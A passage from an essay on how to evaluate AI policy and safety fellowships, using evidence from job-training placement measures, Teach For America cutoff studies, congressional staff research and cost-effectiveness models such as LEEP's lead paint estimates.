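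Length of stay also has to be compared with a counterfactual. If a fellow would have entered government two years later without the programme, its main effect was to start her government career two years earlier, but a retention rate counts all her years there as the programme's effect.

### A test from job training

Job-training programmes have long measured success by placement, and researchers have tested this measure against a randomised experiment. The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) created what was then the main American training programme for disadvantaged workers. Its centres could earn extra money for future trainees if enough of their current trainees had jobs and good wages when they left the programme or shortly afterwards.

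The government wanted training to raise trainees' earnings above what they would have earned without it. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) explains why the government settled for measuring jobs and wages. Measuring the gain itself takes years and costs much more, and managers need quick feedback. But the cheaper measures include no counterfactual, so a centre could do well on them by admitting people who would have found jobs anyway, a practice known as cream skimming.

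In the experiment, 16 of the more than 600 centres randomly assigned accepted applicants to a group that could enter the programme or a control group that could not enter for 18 months. Researchers tracked both groups' jobs and earnings, and followed a smaller sample for 30 months. *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) used the data to test whether the official measures identified the people who gained most.

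Nobody can observe an individual's gain, so they divided adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, education, training centre and time since their last job. They calculated each subgroup's average gain by comparing trainees with controls, then checked whether subgroups with better short-run results had also gained more. The table gives the results for earnings over 30 months, with standard errors in brackets.

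| Subgroup's short-run result | Difference in women's earnings gain | Difference in men's earnings gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage at the end of the programme $1 higher | −$1,730 (1,281) | −$1,406 (1,653) |
| Weekly earnings 13 weeks later $20 higher | −$241 (731) | −$415 (636) |
| Employment at the end 10 points higher | −$207 (393) | +$367 (587) |
| Employment 13 weeks later 10 points higher | −$187 (624) | +$1,872 (984) |

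If the short-run measures were good proxies, all eight numbers would be clearly positive. Six are negative, and only the last figure for men comes close to a reliable positive relationship. Of the 32 relationships tested, which also covered employment and the first 18 months, 20 were negative. No measure explained more than about 12% of the variation in gains between subgroups, and waiting 13 weeks before measuring usually made the prediction worse.

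The evidence that the relationships are negative is weaker than the evidence that there is no useful positive one. Only one of the 32 relationships, a negative one, is significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one or two significant results. Heckman and colleagues describe the correlation as essentially zero, which seems the fairest summary. A manager who rewarded centres for these measures would have been rewarding them mostly for chance differences.

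They also tried a method that assumes training does not change people's ranking by earnings. This let them compare the median earner among the trainees with the median earner among the controls, and so on up the scale. Women in the bottom fifth had no earnings in either group. From there almost to the top, training raised earnings over 18 months by a roughly constant $800. A woman with high earnings after training had therefore gained about as much as one with modest earnings, even though she would have looked like a much greater success in the centre's records.

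The result also suggests that cream skimming did little harm in this programme, because the people who were easiest to place gained about as much as most others. A fellowship that picks applicants with excellent prospects may also be choosing well if those applicants can make the most use of a government job, but its retention rate doesn't show whether they can.

Six other studies have made similar comparisons. Four found little or no useful relationship between short-run measures and a programme's effects. One of these four looked at the Job Corps, a training programme for young people, and found that centres with consistently high performance rankings had no larger effects than those with low ones. The other two studies had more mixed results. Short-run measures predicted effects best in a programme that gave similar people the same training for one occupation, home health care.

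### What happens when funders reward placements

Training centres also learned to improve their numbers without helping anyone. *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) describes how some centres enrolled people for job-search help only after they had found work. Others kept people without jobs in "dead-end job clubs", or timed weak trainees' departures to do the least damage to the centre's record. Caseworkers told researchers that they gave the targets little weight, yet they tended to admit people who would help meet them.

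A target can lead even honest staff to make bad decisions. In a hypothetical example from Heckman and colleagues, centres switch people from classroom training to job-search help because job-search help produces better short-run results. The same numbers can apply to a fellowship with two kinds of fellow and two kinds of host.

| Fellow and host | Impact per fellow | Share still in policy a year later |
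|---|---|---|
| Engineer at a regulator | 100 | 20% |
| Engineer at a think tank | 40 | 40% |
| Lawyer at a regulator | 30 | 10% |
| Lawyer at a think tank | 40 | 40% |

A programme with equal numbers of engineers and lawyers has the most impact if it sends the engineers to regulators and the lawyers to think tanks, which gives an average impact of 70 and a retention rate of 30%. If a donor rewards retention, the programme will send everyone to think tanks, which raises retention to 40% but cuts the average impact to 40. The donor sees an improvement, and an analyst who looks only at the new data will not find the loss of impact either, because every fellow now has the same impact and the same chance of staying.

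A measure that works reasonably well may therefore stop working once people are rewarded for doing well on it. A fellowship under pressure to report high placement rates could favour applicants who already have policy job offers, or wait until former fellows find work before counting them as alumni. The critics in the Washington Examiner do not accuse Horizon of either. Donors can discourage such practices by asking for a list of everyone who started the programme, with their jobs on the same date each year.

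### How far job training resembles policy work

Heckman and colleagues used the experiment's data to test whether short-run results identify the people who benefit most from training, which is separate from whether training works. JTPA raised many women's earnings even though its performance measures could not identify which women had benefited. Similarly, Horizon's figures could be poor evidence of impact even if the fellowship were very effective.

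Placement counts for both job training and policy fellowships include people who would have found such jobs without the programme. The counts can also be taken too early. Training sometimes leads people to study further, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later, so an early measurement can miss the benefit. Similarly, a fellow who leaves government for a doctorate in computer science would reduce a fellowship's retention rate, although she might return better able to advise a regulator. Zwetsloot expects many of Horizon's benefits to be long-term and hard to pin down.

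In one respect, placement is a weaker measure for policy fellowships than for training programmes, because a fellow's job is several steps from an effect on policy, and each step can fail. A trainee's job directly provides the earnings that a training programme is trying to raise.

The job-training results are also a less reliable guide to policy fellowships because JTPA served disadvantaged workers looking for many kinds of work, while fellowships choose highly qualified people, often with rare specialist knowledge. The one clearly favourable study suggests that a count may be a better proxy when the placements are much alike. For example, the count might be informative for a fellowship that placed only machine-learning engineers in the same job at one agency. Horizon's placements range from the Senate Commerce Committee to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, so its total combines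 jobs with very different opportunities to affect policy.

Heckman and colleagues also point out that targets may make staff work harder, a benefit their analysis cannot detect. If extra effort raised every trainee's earnings by $100, the relationship between short-run results and gains would not change. A placement target might similarly lead a fellowship to recruit more hosts and prepare its fellows better. A donor could reasonably use a target for that purpose while looking elsewhere for evidence of impact.

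### Do fellows add seats or fill them?

A randomised experiment can miss displacement entirely. Suppose 60% of trainees and 50% of controls find work, but local employers have a fixed number of vacancies. The experiment shows a gain of ten percentage points, but total employment has not changed, because each additional job for a trainee is one that somebody else did not get. The model that Heckman and colleagues use to analyse training centres leaves out such effects on the wider labour market. To measure them, researchers would have to offer training to a large share of jobseekers in some towns and a small share in others, then check whether untrained jobseekers did worse where more people were trained. Comparisons between fellows and applicants who almost won a fellowship can miss displacement in the same way.

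Supporters of fellowships can reply that an outside salary creates a new position, since an office with money for eight staff can have a ninth if Horizon pays. Representative Nathaniel Moran, who is recruiting a fellow to work only on AI, told Irwin that the fellow would be "an additional person, on top of the legislative staffer". House members do not appear to directly employ anyone else to work only on AI, so such a fellow is unlikely to be taking an existing job of that kind.

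Horizon's claim that most of its fellows receive several offers also supports this reply. If several hosts compete for each fellow, some get none, and one more fellow would probably fill a place that would otherwise be empty. But a host that gets none may turn to TechCongress or another programme that offers staff at little or no cost. A new fellowship might then mostly displace fellows from older ones.

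Free specialists can also displace future employees, because an office that gets a new AI fellow every year has less reason to pay for a permanent expert. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships alone are not a long-term solution, because government needs this expertise permanently and in-house. If former host offices later funded their own AI jobs, that would be evidence against fellows delaying such hiring.

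The reply is strongest during the fellowship and weaker afterwards. Suppose a fellow spends one year in an extra seat, then four years in a permanent government job that would otherwise have gone to someone 80% as useful. The gain is

1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 years of a fellow's work.

A retention figure counts all five years as a success, but displacement is most likely in the permanent job, which programmes and critics both cite as evidence of lasting influence.

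### Scarce expertise

Displacement matters less if the next candidate would have been much worse. While hiring for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, in 2019, Zwetsloot found that many applicants knew the technology well but were risky to hire because they had no policy experience. It was often easier to hire policy specialists and teach them the basics of AI. A fellowship can help here by bringing in people whom employers want but would otherwise consider too risky to hire.

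He also described a Horizon fellow who helped run a federal programme that sent out free COVID tests and masks. The fellow worked in a new office that might otherwise have had trouble finding staff. If the job would have stayed empty, the fellow displaced no one, and their full contribution counts. However, this is the director's account of one of the fellowship's best cases, and the office may have struggled to hire anyone at all, not just experts in new technology.

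How much scarcity matters depends on the task. If a committee has to decide which AI models a safety law should cover, a policy generalist might be only 30% as useful as an engineer who has trained such models. If every contested seat in the earlier example involved work like this, the gain from 20 placements would rise from 5.2 to 8.2. For a job that is mainly arranging hearings and negotiating with other offices, the generalist may be the better choice. Zelizer's briefing experiments did not compare an expert with another hire, so they can't show how large the difference is.

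Placements can also add less as more engineers move into policy, because the candidates whom hosts would otherwise have hired get better. A programme that attracted talent to the field would then reduce the value of its own later placements, while its annual count continued to rise. An evaluator should therefore ask hosts each year whom they would have hired instead, rather than rely on answers from when the programme began.

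### Placement as a first step

A fellow must get a job in a senator's office before advising the senator from inside it. Placement is therefore a hoop test for this kind of programme, meaning that it is necessary for impact but not sufficient. Passing the test is weak evidence of impact, because an ineffective programme that pays its fellows' salaries can probably place most of them too.

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that a fellowship substantially improves policy. Suppose also that an effective programme has a 98% chance of placing nearly all its fellows, and an ineffective one has a 90% chance. If the fellowship places nearly all its fellows, the funder's probability should rise from 30% to only 32%. If it doesn't, the probability should fall to 8%. Successful placement would be more informative in a field where hosts were reluctant to accept outsiders. If an ineffective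 programme had only a 40% chance of placing nearly all its fellows, success would raise the probability to 51%.

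## Career tracking

Career tracking means recording where people work, and what they do there, for several years after they apply to a programme. A tracking study can follow both the applicants a fellowship accepted and those it rejected, while a placement count covers only those accepted. A difference between the two groups' careers is evidence of what the fellowship changed.

### What to record

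At each follow-up, an evaluator should record the person's employer, role and responsibilities, the decisions they worked on and, if they have left a job, when and why. For a congressional aide, the decisions could be specific bills, letters and hearings, which an outsider can look up. The reason for leaving matters because the length of time an aide stayed doesn't show whether she left for a better job at a regulator or because nobody asked her advice.

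Junior political jobs are short, so follow-ups have to be frequent. *Puppetmasters or Pawns?* (Kao and Ji, 2025) uses payroll records from the US House of Representatives for 2016 to 2022. The average member of a representative's personal staff stayed in Congress for just over two years and held each job title for 1.3 years. A survey every three years would miss many of these jobs, while an annual survey that asks for start and end dates would catch nearly all of them.

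Studies that compare fellows with rejected applicants should measure time from the admission decision for both groups. If a study surveys fellows one year after a two-year fellowship ends and rejected applicants one year after the decision, the fellows have had three years to find a policy job and the rejected applicants have had one. Comparisons between cohorts should also use the same length of time since admission. In a 2025 alumni survey by MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, 83% of respondents from one cohort had published since taking part, compared with 33% from a cohort two rounds later. The later cohort had had less time to publish, which probably explains at least part of the gap.

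Evaluators can do much of their career tracking with public records. The House publishes its payroll every quarter, and Kao and Ji used it to identify about 15,000 staffers without contacting any of them. Many people also list their jobs online. These sources give employers and dates but rarely show what someone did, so an evaluator might use them for everybody and interview people only about policy decisions.

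### People who do not answer

Suppose a fellowship has 100 alumni, of whom 60 work in policy. Those in policy are proud of it, and 60% of them answer a survey, compared with 25% of the others. The evaluator receives 36 replies from people in policy and 10 from the rest, and reports that 78% of alumni work in policy, when the true figure is 60%. From the replies alone, she can conclude only that the share is between 36%, if none of the missing 54 work in policy, and 90%, if they all do.

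A comparison group doesn't automatically remove this bias. Suppose that 60% of rejected applicants work in policy too, but that they are equally likely to respond whether or not they work in policy. Survey results would show 60% of rejected applicants and 78% of alumni working in policy, an apparent gain of 18 percentage points from a fellowship that had no effect.

The evaluator can reduce the problem by contacting both groups in the same way and equally often, then looking up the public profiles of everyone who didn't reply. She should also publish the response rate for each group, which few programmes do. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reviewed what 17 programmes in AI safety and governance, including the Horizon fellowship, had published. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results.

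### What alumni think they would have done

None of the 17 programmes had published results for a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. Those that discussed counterfactual impact relied on asking participants about it.

The answers can be useful when the question is concrete. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 10% of alumni said that the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. An evaluator could check such an answer against the person's drafts and plans. In response to a vaguer question, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, a figure that Ryan Kidd of MATS cited in reply to Thomas-Walters. If "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" an 80% chance, the share of publications that depended on MATS could be from 16% to 62%, even if every respondent judged their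 own case perfectly.

In the 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how it had helped them. They cited better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Better skills should improve a person's later work, whereas a stronger CV may only help them get a job ahead of a similar candidate. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as evidence about the upper bound of its impact.

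Thomas-Walters also notes that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but people willing to take part unpaid may still have needed the program's mentorship.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay avoided the response problem by reviewing more than 600 online profiles of people from nine AI safety and governance fellowships. He found that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, a figure he describes as preliminary, and that over 10% had gone on to another fellowship. He left open how many would have entered the field without a fellowship, and asked for collaborators to study that question.

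The figures that programmes use to promote themselves are harder to interpret. According to Thomas-Walters, BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, reports that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define such a role or give the number of graduates. The Talos Fellowship, an AI governance programme, gives a clearer figure, 58 of 83 alumni, but in a donation appeal. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* presents testimonials from twelve of more than 200 fellows. One of the twelve credits the programme with a "big counterfactual impact". That fellow may be right, but a programme of this size could nearly always find twelve satisfied participants to quote.

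A better survey would ask all finalists, before the decision, what they expect to do if they are rejected. The evaluator can then compare the rejected finalists' predictions with what they actually did. If 40% of them expected to be working in policy two years later and 60% were, the fellows' predictions were probably also too pessimistic, and she can correct for this when she estimates what the fellows would have done without the fellowship.

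### Choosing a comparison group

The table lists five designs from weakest to strongest.

| Design | Compares fellows with | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Alumni survey | What they think they would have done | They can only guess, and satisfied alumni answer more often |
| Matched comparison | People with similar degrees, experience and age who did not take part | The others may never have wanted a policy job |
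| Near-miss applicants | Finalists whom the programme narrowly rejected | The selectors may have been right to prefer the fellows |
| Selection cutoff | Applicants whose scores fell just below the line | The study needs many applicants close to the line |
| Lottery | Qualified finalists who lost a random draw | The programme gives up some control over whom it admits |

Matching can account for people's degrees or previous jobs, but not their ambition. Some researchers have compared people who accepted a place with people who were offered one and declined. Both groups were motivated enough to apply and impressed the selectors, but those who declined may have had a better offer or lost interest, and either would affect their later careers.

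Near-miss applicants are a better comparison group because they wanted the place and did not turn it down. How similar they are to fellows depends on how well selectors can tell finalists apart. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's later reassessment of 60 junior AI safety researchers, in which the two strongest were people who had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". If selectors are that uncertain, the last person admitted and the first rejected are probably very similar.

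But rejected finalists often find another route into policy work. If half of them join a rival fellowship, the study measures how much better this fellowship is than the alternatives. That helps a donor choose one programme to support, but it could make fellowships as a whole look ineffective when they are not.

### A selection cutoff at Teach For America

Teach For America (TFA) recruits recent graduates to teach for two years in schools in low-income areas, and hopes they will keep working against educational inequality afterwards. Like a policy fellowship, it tries to change people's careers through a temporary job. In 2007 it began ranking finalists by a weighted average of their interview scores.

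*The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes* (Dobbie and Fryer, 2015) used the scores for a regression discontinuity design. The researcher plots an outcome against the score, fits a curve on each side of the cutoff and measures the jump between the curves at the cutoff. Applicants' talent and motivation should change gradually with their scores, so a jump there probably comes from the programme. Interviewers could not give a favoured applicant a score just above the cutoff on purpose, because TFA did not know the cutoff until months after the interviews.

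TFA reviewed borderline applicants a second time instead of applying the cutoff strictly, and about a fifth of those it selected declined. Crossing the cutoff raised an applicant's chance of selection by about 42 percentage points and of serving by about 36. Dividing the jump in an outcome at the cutoff by the jump in the share who served gives the effect of serving, just as dividing the effect of offering meetings by the share of legislators who accept gives the effect of a meeting.

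Dobbie and Fryer estimated that serving made people 36.5 percentage points more likely to work in a school a year after their service ended, and 43.3 points more likely to have a job in education. Being above the cutoff raised the share of people who served by only about 36 points, so the 36.5-point effect corresponds to a jump of roughly 13 points at the cutoff in the share working in a school.

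The survey had a low response rate. About 40% of TFA alumni answered, compared with 27% of other applicants, even though the researchers made extra phone calls to the latter. If serving made people 13 points more likely to answer, the response rate should jump by almost five points at the cutoff, but Dobbie and Fryer found no such jump. Different kinds of people may still have answered on each side, and respondents just above the cutoff did have lower college grades than those just below it. Still, a comparison of all alumni with all rejected applicants would have been much less trustworthy.

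Mo and Conn (2018), in *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?*, used the cutoff to study beliefs. They emailed 91,752 people who had applied between 2007 and 2013, and 24,938 started the survey, roughly 11 times the number of respondents from the 2007 cohort in the earlier study. TFA had newer addresses for some of its alumni, but they wrote to everyone at the address on their application so that out-of-date addresses would be equally common in both groups. Alumni still responded more often (34% versus 24%). Serving in TFA made people more likely to see America's economic and political systems as unfair, and the change lasted.

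These studies are good evidence that two years in a job can redirect a career, but the effect of a policy fellowship may be much smaller. Dobbie and Fryer note that the vast majority of TFA applicants would not have gone into teaching without it. Many finalists for a policy fellowship, by contrast, are already looking for policy jobs. Some TFA alumni who were teaching a year later may also have simply stayed at the same school. However, Dobbie and Fryer used differences in the admission rules that applied before 2007 to study earlier cohorts, and found that those alumni were also more likely to work in education.

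### Lotteries among finalists

In a lottery, a fellowship chooses more finalists than it has places for, all of whom it would be happy to accept, and then draws names. If it has 54 finalists and 27 places, the winners and losers will differ only by chance. Programmes that leave the final choice to host offices can use the draw to decide who meets the hosts. The evaluator should then estimate the intention-to-treat effect, which compares all the winners, including those no host chose, with all the losers.

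Some people consider it unfair to reject a programme's best applicant at random. A programme can admit its clear favourites and draw lots only for the remaining places, but the estimated impact will then apply only to the people in the draw.

Kidd gave other reasons against randomising admission to MATS. Its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and he fears that weaker fellows would waste the mentors' time. He also expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so he thinks making even one cohort worse would do a lot of harm. Thomas-Walters replied that these were reasons to do a retrospective study instead. A programme could compare past fellows with near-miss applicants using scores it already has, without changing its admissions process.

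Her reply seems right, but a retrospective study is easier to manipulate. A programme could analyse its own records privately and publish the result only if it was favourable. Thomas-Walters therefore recommends publishing the outcome definitions and the planned analysis before anyone sees the data. She also suggests that the people who classify applicants' later jobs should not know who was a fellow. Programmes may need past applicants' consent to use their scores, which were collected for a different purpose.

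A commenter from ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, pointed out another limitation of cutoff studies. The 15th and 16th candidates may be almost interchangeable, but the programme mainly exists for its three best participants, who may have more impact than the other 12 combined. A cutoff study never compares those three with anyone. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right, since a programme might only slightly improve a top participant's chances of success and still achieve most of its impact through those participants. The cutoff result is therefore better evidence on whether to expand a programme from 60 places to 70 than on whether the programme should exist.

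### The sample-size problem

Suppose an evaluator follows 27 fellows and 27 near-miss applicants, and 40% of the near-miss applicants later have policy jobs. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, the study has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The smallest gap that meets this standard is approximately

2.8 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / n],

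where p₁ is the share of fellows in policy jobs, p₀ is the share of near-miss applicants, and n is the number of people in each group. With p₀ at 0.40 and n at 27, p₁ has to be about 0.75. The study can reliably detect only a gap of about 35 percentage points.

A fellowship with a much smaller effect could still be worth funding. If it raised the share in policy from 40% to 55%, each cohort would put four more people into policy jobs. The study would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting this. A statistically significant estimate would have to be about 26 points or more, so it would overstate the true effect by at least three-quarters. The study would more likely be inconclusive. For example, if 15 fellows and 11 near-miss applicants had policy jobs, the estimated gain would be 15 points, with a plausible range from −12 to +41. That result would not be good evidence that the fellowship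 had failed.

Pooling cohorts and programmes makes smaller effects detectable.

| What the study pools | Fellows | Near-miss applicants | Smallest gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cohort | 27 | 27 | 35 points |
| Two cohorts | 54 | 54 | 26 points |
| Five cohorts | 135 | 135 | 17 points |
| Five cohorts at each of four programmes | 540 | 540 | 8 points |

Halving the detectable gap takes about four times as many people. A single programme might need five years to be able to detect a gap of 17 points, but several programmes together could do it much sooner. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026 alone, so a shortage of fellows is not the main obstacle. The programmes would have to agree on what counts as a policy job and record fellows' jobs on the same schedule.

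The evaluator should compare fellows with near-miss applicants from the same programme and year, because some programmes attract stronger applicants than others. She also needs a rule for people who appear twice, such as someone rejected by one fellowship and accepted by another. A pooled estimate averages the programmes' effects, so an excellent programme and a useless one could together look mediocre.

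Following more rejected applicants is a cheaper way to gain precision. With 27 fellows and 108 rejected applicants, the smallest detectable gap falls from 35 percentage points to 28. But the extra applicants come from further down the ranking, so they are less like the fellows.

Cutoff designs need far more people than these figures suggest. If crossing the cutoff raises participation by only 36 points, as at TFA, a 35-point effect of taking part produces a jump of under 13 points at the cutoff. Detecting that jump takes about 240 people on each side instead of 27, and more once you allow for the uncertainty in fitting the curves.

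In some AI programmes, passing the score cutoff has even less effect on who gets a place. About 2,200 people applied to the MATS cohort of summer 2026. Roughly 600 passed the scored stage, then mentors ranked them and MATS made about 120 offers. If passing the cutoff raised an applicant's chance of a place by ten percentage points, the study would need more than 3,000 people on each side of it, which exceeds the total number of applicants. Comparing the last people mentors accepted with the first on their waiting lists would be more practical. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* reports about 445 applicants through its policy and strategy track and 250 through technical governance, so these tracks could contribute near-miss applicants to a pooled study.

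### The 2018 TechCongress evaluation

Interviews can show what fellows did, but not what would have happened otherwise. Shorr (2018) interviewed ten TechCongress fellows and seven of their supervisors for *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*. Seven fellows had used letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, six had worked on hearings, and five had sat in on meetings with visitors, where they could challenge doubtful technical claims. Only two had worked on bills. One had phoned other offices to talk them out of technology proposals that seemed misguided, sometimes successfully, and that work would not appear in any list of bills or laws.

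Two of the fellows became permanent staff in the Senate offices that had hosted them. TechCongress considers this the clearest form of success, because it wants Congress to pay for its own technologists. Only five of the ten fellows had finished their placements, so the rate among them was two in five. Even if the five who had finished were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Tracking the jobs as well as the people would show whether the two offices kept employing technologists after these fellows left.

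Shorr considered TechCongress's success "clearly evident" from its placements, the satisfaction of fellows and hosts, its reputation and the two permanent hires. The evaluation was meant to find out what made fellows effective, not to judge performance, and it had no comparison group. Its findings are useful for training fellows. For example, one successful fellow credited experience as an activist more than engineering skill.

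Some supervisors compared TechCongress fellows with others they had hosted. One preferred them to fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which places scientists in government, because the AAAS fellows had trouble moving beyond their research specialties and knew less about how government works. This is closer to the comparison a funder needs, but it is one person's opinion and not enough to judge the AAAS programme by.

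### Do people in these jobs change what Congress does?

Tracking can show that a fellowship put more people into congressional offices. The effect on legislation depends on how much influence congressional staff have, which researchers have studied with much larger samples.

*How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) examined House members from 1997 to 2013. It used a score based on how many bills a member introduces, how far the bills get and how important they are, with an average of 1. It controlled for lasting differences between members, so that naturally effective members who attract good staff would not distort the result.

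More experienced legislative staff brought no clear benefit to the average member. For first-term members, five more years of combined staff experience was associated with a score about 11% higher, although the plausible range ran from almost zero to 21%. Committee chairs gained the most. The same five years was associated with a rise of about 0.67 in a chair's score, compared with 0.07 for a first-term member. Larger staffs and higher spending on staff made no detectable difference.

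These results suggest that a fellow's influence depends heavily on whom the fellow works for. They also concern experience in Congress, which a newly arrived engineer lacks, so they are stronger evidence for helping people stay than for placing new ones. The relationship may not be entirely causal, because experienced aides may move to members whose bills are about to succeed.

Some evidence that losing staff reduces a member's output comes from 1995, when the House barred certain groups of members from using its official resources and the groups' leaders suddenly lost staff. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* reports that these leaders became less effective, even after adjusting for their party's standing and their positions of influence. The adjustment matters because control of the House changed hands that year.

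Staff may also carry ideas and methods between offices. Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, found that members who had employed the same senior aide were more alike in effectiveness than their other characteristics would predict. When policy staff were included, members who shared an aide also voted more alike. If aides cause this similarity, a fellow who changes offices could influence both offices, and a tracker should record each move. But aides may also seek jobs with members who resemble their last employer. Kao and Ji criticise the study for assuming that, after its statistical adjustments, staff end up in offices as if by chance.

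Kao and Ji studied about 2,800 staffers who changed offices. If an office starts writing more bills when an aide arrives and her old office starts writing fewer, the aide was probably responsible for some of the output. They estimate that staff account for at least 40% of the difference in bills written between more and less productive offices. If a productive office writes 30 bills and an unproductive one writes 10, staff would account for at least eight of the 20 extra bills. Those eight are the work of a whole team of up to 18 full-time members. Most bills also die in committee.

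They also found that staffers contributed less to bill-writing after promotion to chief of staff. A chief of staff may influence policy in other ways, such as deciding which issues the office works on, but a tracking study should not assume every promotion increases a former fellow's impact. It should record the employer's position as well as the fellow's title, because a junior aide to a committee chair may have more opportunity to change a law than a chief of staff to a member with little power.

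## Cost-effectiveness models and the division of credit

A funder choosing between a fellowship, a lobbying campaign and a research grant needs a common measure. Modellers construct one by multiplying estimates of how much good a policy does, how long it lasts and how much the effort changed its chance of being adopted, then dividing by the cost. The kinds of study described so far can supply some of these estimates, but modellers often have to guess the most important one.

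### Two formulas

For a bill that may never pass, modellers use the change in its chances:

expected gain = change in the probability of adoption × yearly benefit × years the policy lasts.

For a policy that governments will probably adopt sooner or later, they use the time saved:

gain = yearly benefit × years by which the effort brought adoption forward.

The campaign for the breach-reporting bill raised the bill's chance of passing from 30% to 34%. If the law does 100 units of good a year for eight years, the campaign's expected gain is 0.04 × 100 × 8, or 32 units. A group that claims credit for all of the law's benefits reports 800 units, which overstates its impact by a factor of 25.

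An evaluator who looks back after the bill has passed gets a third figure. If the campaign never hurts the bill, there is a 12% chance that it made the difference, which is worth about 94 units. This is consistent with the figure of 32 units, because the bill passes in only 34 of 100 sessions and the campaign gains nothing in the other 66. But a funder who studies only successful campaigns and expects the next one to be worth 94 units will overestimate its value by a factor of about three.

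The answer also depends on the baseline and on whether a later government repeals the law. In the climate model in Founders Pledge's *Methodological Appendix* (2025), American regulations and laws that need only a simple majority have a 50% chance of reversal every four-year term, while laws that need a 60% majority have a 10% chance. The table applies these probabilities once, halfway through the eight years, and keeps the law's chance of passing with the campaign at 34%.

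| Chance of passing without the campaign | Gain with no repeal | Gain with a 10% chance of repeal | Gain with a 50% chance of repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 64 | 61 | 48 |
| 30% | 32 | 30 | 24 |
| 32% | 16 | 15 | 12 |
| 34% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An error of a few points in the baseline matters more here than the difference between a fragile law and a durable one.

The two formulas can disagree about the same bill because they rest on different assumptions about what happens after a bill fails. The probability formula, as used above, assumes that a failed bill will not pass for eight years. If it would certainly pass three years later, a campaign that changes the outcome gains only three years of the law, and the expected gain falls from 32 units to 12. If there is a 50% chance that it passes three years later, the expected gain is 22. A more general version covers all these cases. For each year,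 the modeller estimates the chance that the law is in force with the campaign, subtracts the chance without it, and multiplies the difference by that year's benefit, then adds up the results for all years.

Few modellers have good evidence about those later years. Of the measures that narrowly passed in American state referendums since 1900, just under 80% were in force a century later, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Policies would be far less durable if they faced a constant 50% chance of reversal each term, because only about 3% would survive five terms. Founders Pledge accepts that its constant rate is a simplification, because a policy that outlasts two administrations is probably settled.

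Losing campaigners often try again, however. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) found in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* that American municipalities whose voters rejected a land preservation measure tended to hold another vote soon, and that about half of second attempts succeeded. A law about a fast-changing technology may also become obsolete long before anyone repeals it, so crediting the breach-reporting campaign with a century of benefits would be rash.

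### Lead paint in Malawi

The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), a charity, tested paint on sale in Malawi and found high levels of lead. Malawi already had a legal limit, but its Bureau of Standards had not enforced it, reportedly because nobody knew that local paint contained lead. After seeing the results, the Bureau agreed to start enforcing the limit.

LEEP (2021) assumed that enforcement would otherwise have begun eight years later, and gave it an 80% chance of going ahead. It estimated a cost of $14 per disability-adjusted life year (DALY) averted, meaning a year of healthy life or an equivalent gain in income, with a 90% range of $6 to $47. LEEP calls the eight-year figure "a guess", based on the Bureau's statements and on not knowing of anyone else working on the problem.

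| Change to the model | Cost per DALY |
|---|---|
| None | $14 |
| Enforcement would have come 4 years later without LEEP | $21 |
| Enforcement would have come 12 years later without LEEP | $12 |
| Paint causes 5% of lead exposure instead of 20% | $48 |
| Paint causes 35% of lead exposure | $7 |
| Compliance stays at 25% for a second year | $17 |

Halving the speed-up reduces the counted costs as well as the benefits, so the cost per unit of benefit does not double. This is because LEEP counts the Malawian government's enforcement spending only for the years it brought forward.

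Later research has tested some of these inputs. Rethink Priorities' *Exposure to lead paint in low- and middle-income countries* attributes about 7.5% of the economic burden of lead to paint, with a range of 2% to 15%. If that is comparable to the share of exposure in LEEP's model, the cost would be roughly $35 per DALY instead of $14. A repeat study in Malawi, reported in Giving What We Can's *Lead Exposure Elimination Project*, found that lead paint's market share had fallen by more than half since 2021. This supports LEEP's assumption that manufacturers would comply, but it can't show when enforcement would have begun without LEEP.

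In 2024, LEEP replaced the Malawi model with one covering 13 countries, which puts the average cost at $4.49 per DALY, with a 90% range of $0.78 to $12.93. LEEP calls the new model "mostly predictive" because enforcement had not yet begun in most of the countries. The model projects that 46.6 million fewer children will be exposed to lead paint by 2100, at a cost of about $4 million, or 9 cents per child. According to Giving What We Can, Founders Pledge had estimated the cost at $1.66 per child. The two estimates probably cover different countries and periods, but a gap of nearly 20 times suggests that the choice of model greatly affects the result. LEEP's *2025 in Review* raises the projection to 97.8 million children in 40 countries, "if programs succeed".

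### Pesticides, climate and AI safety

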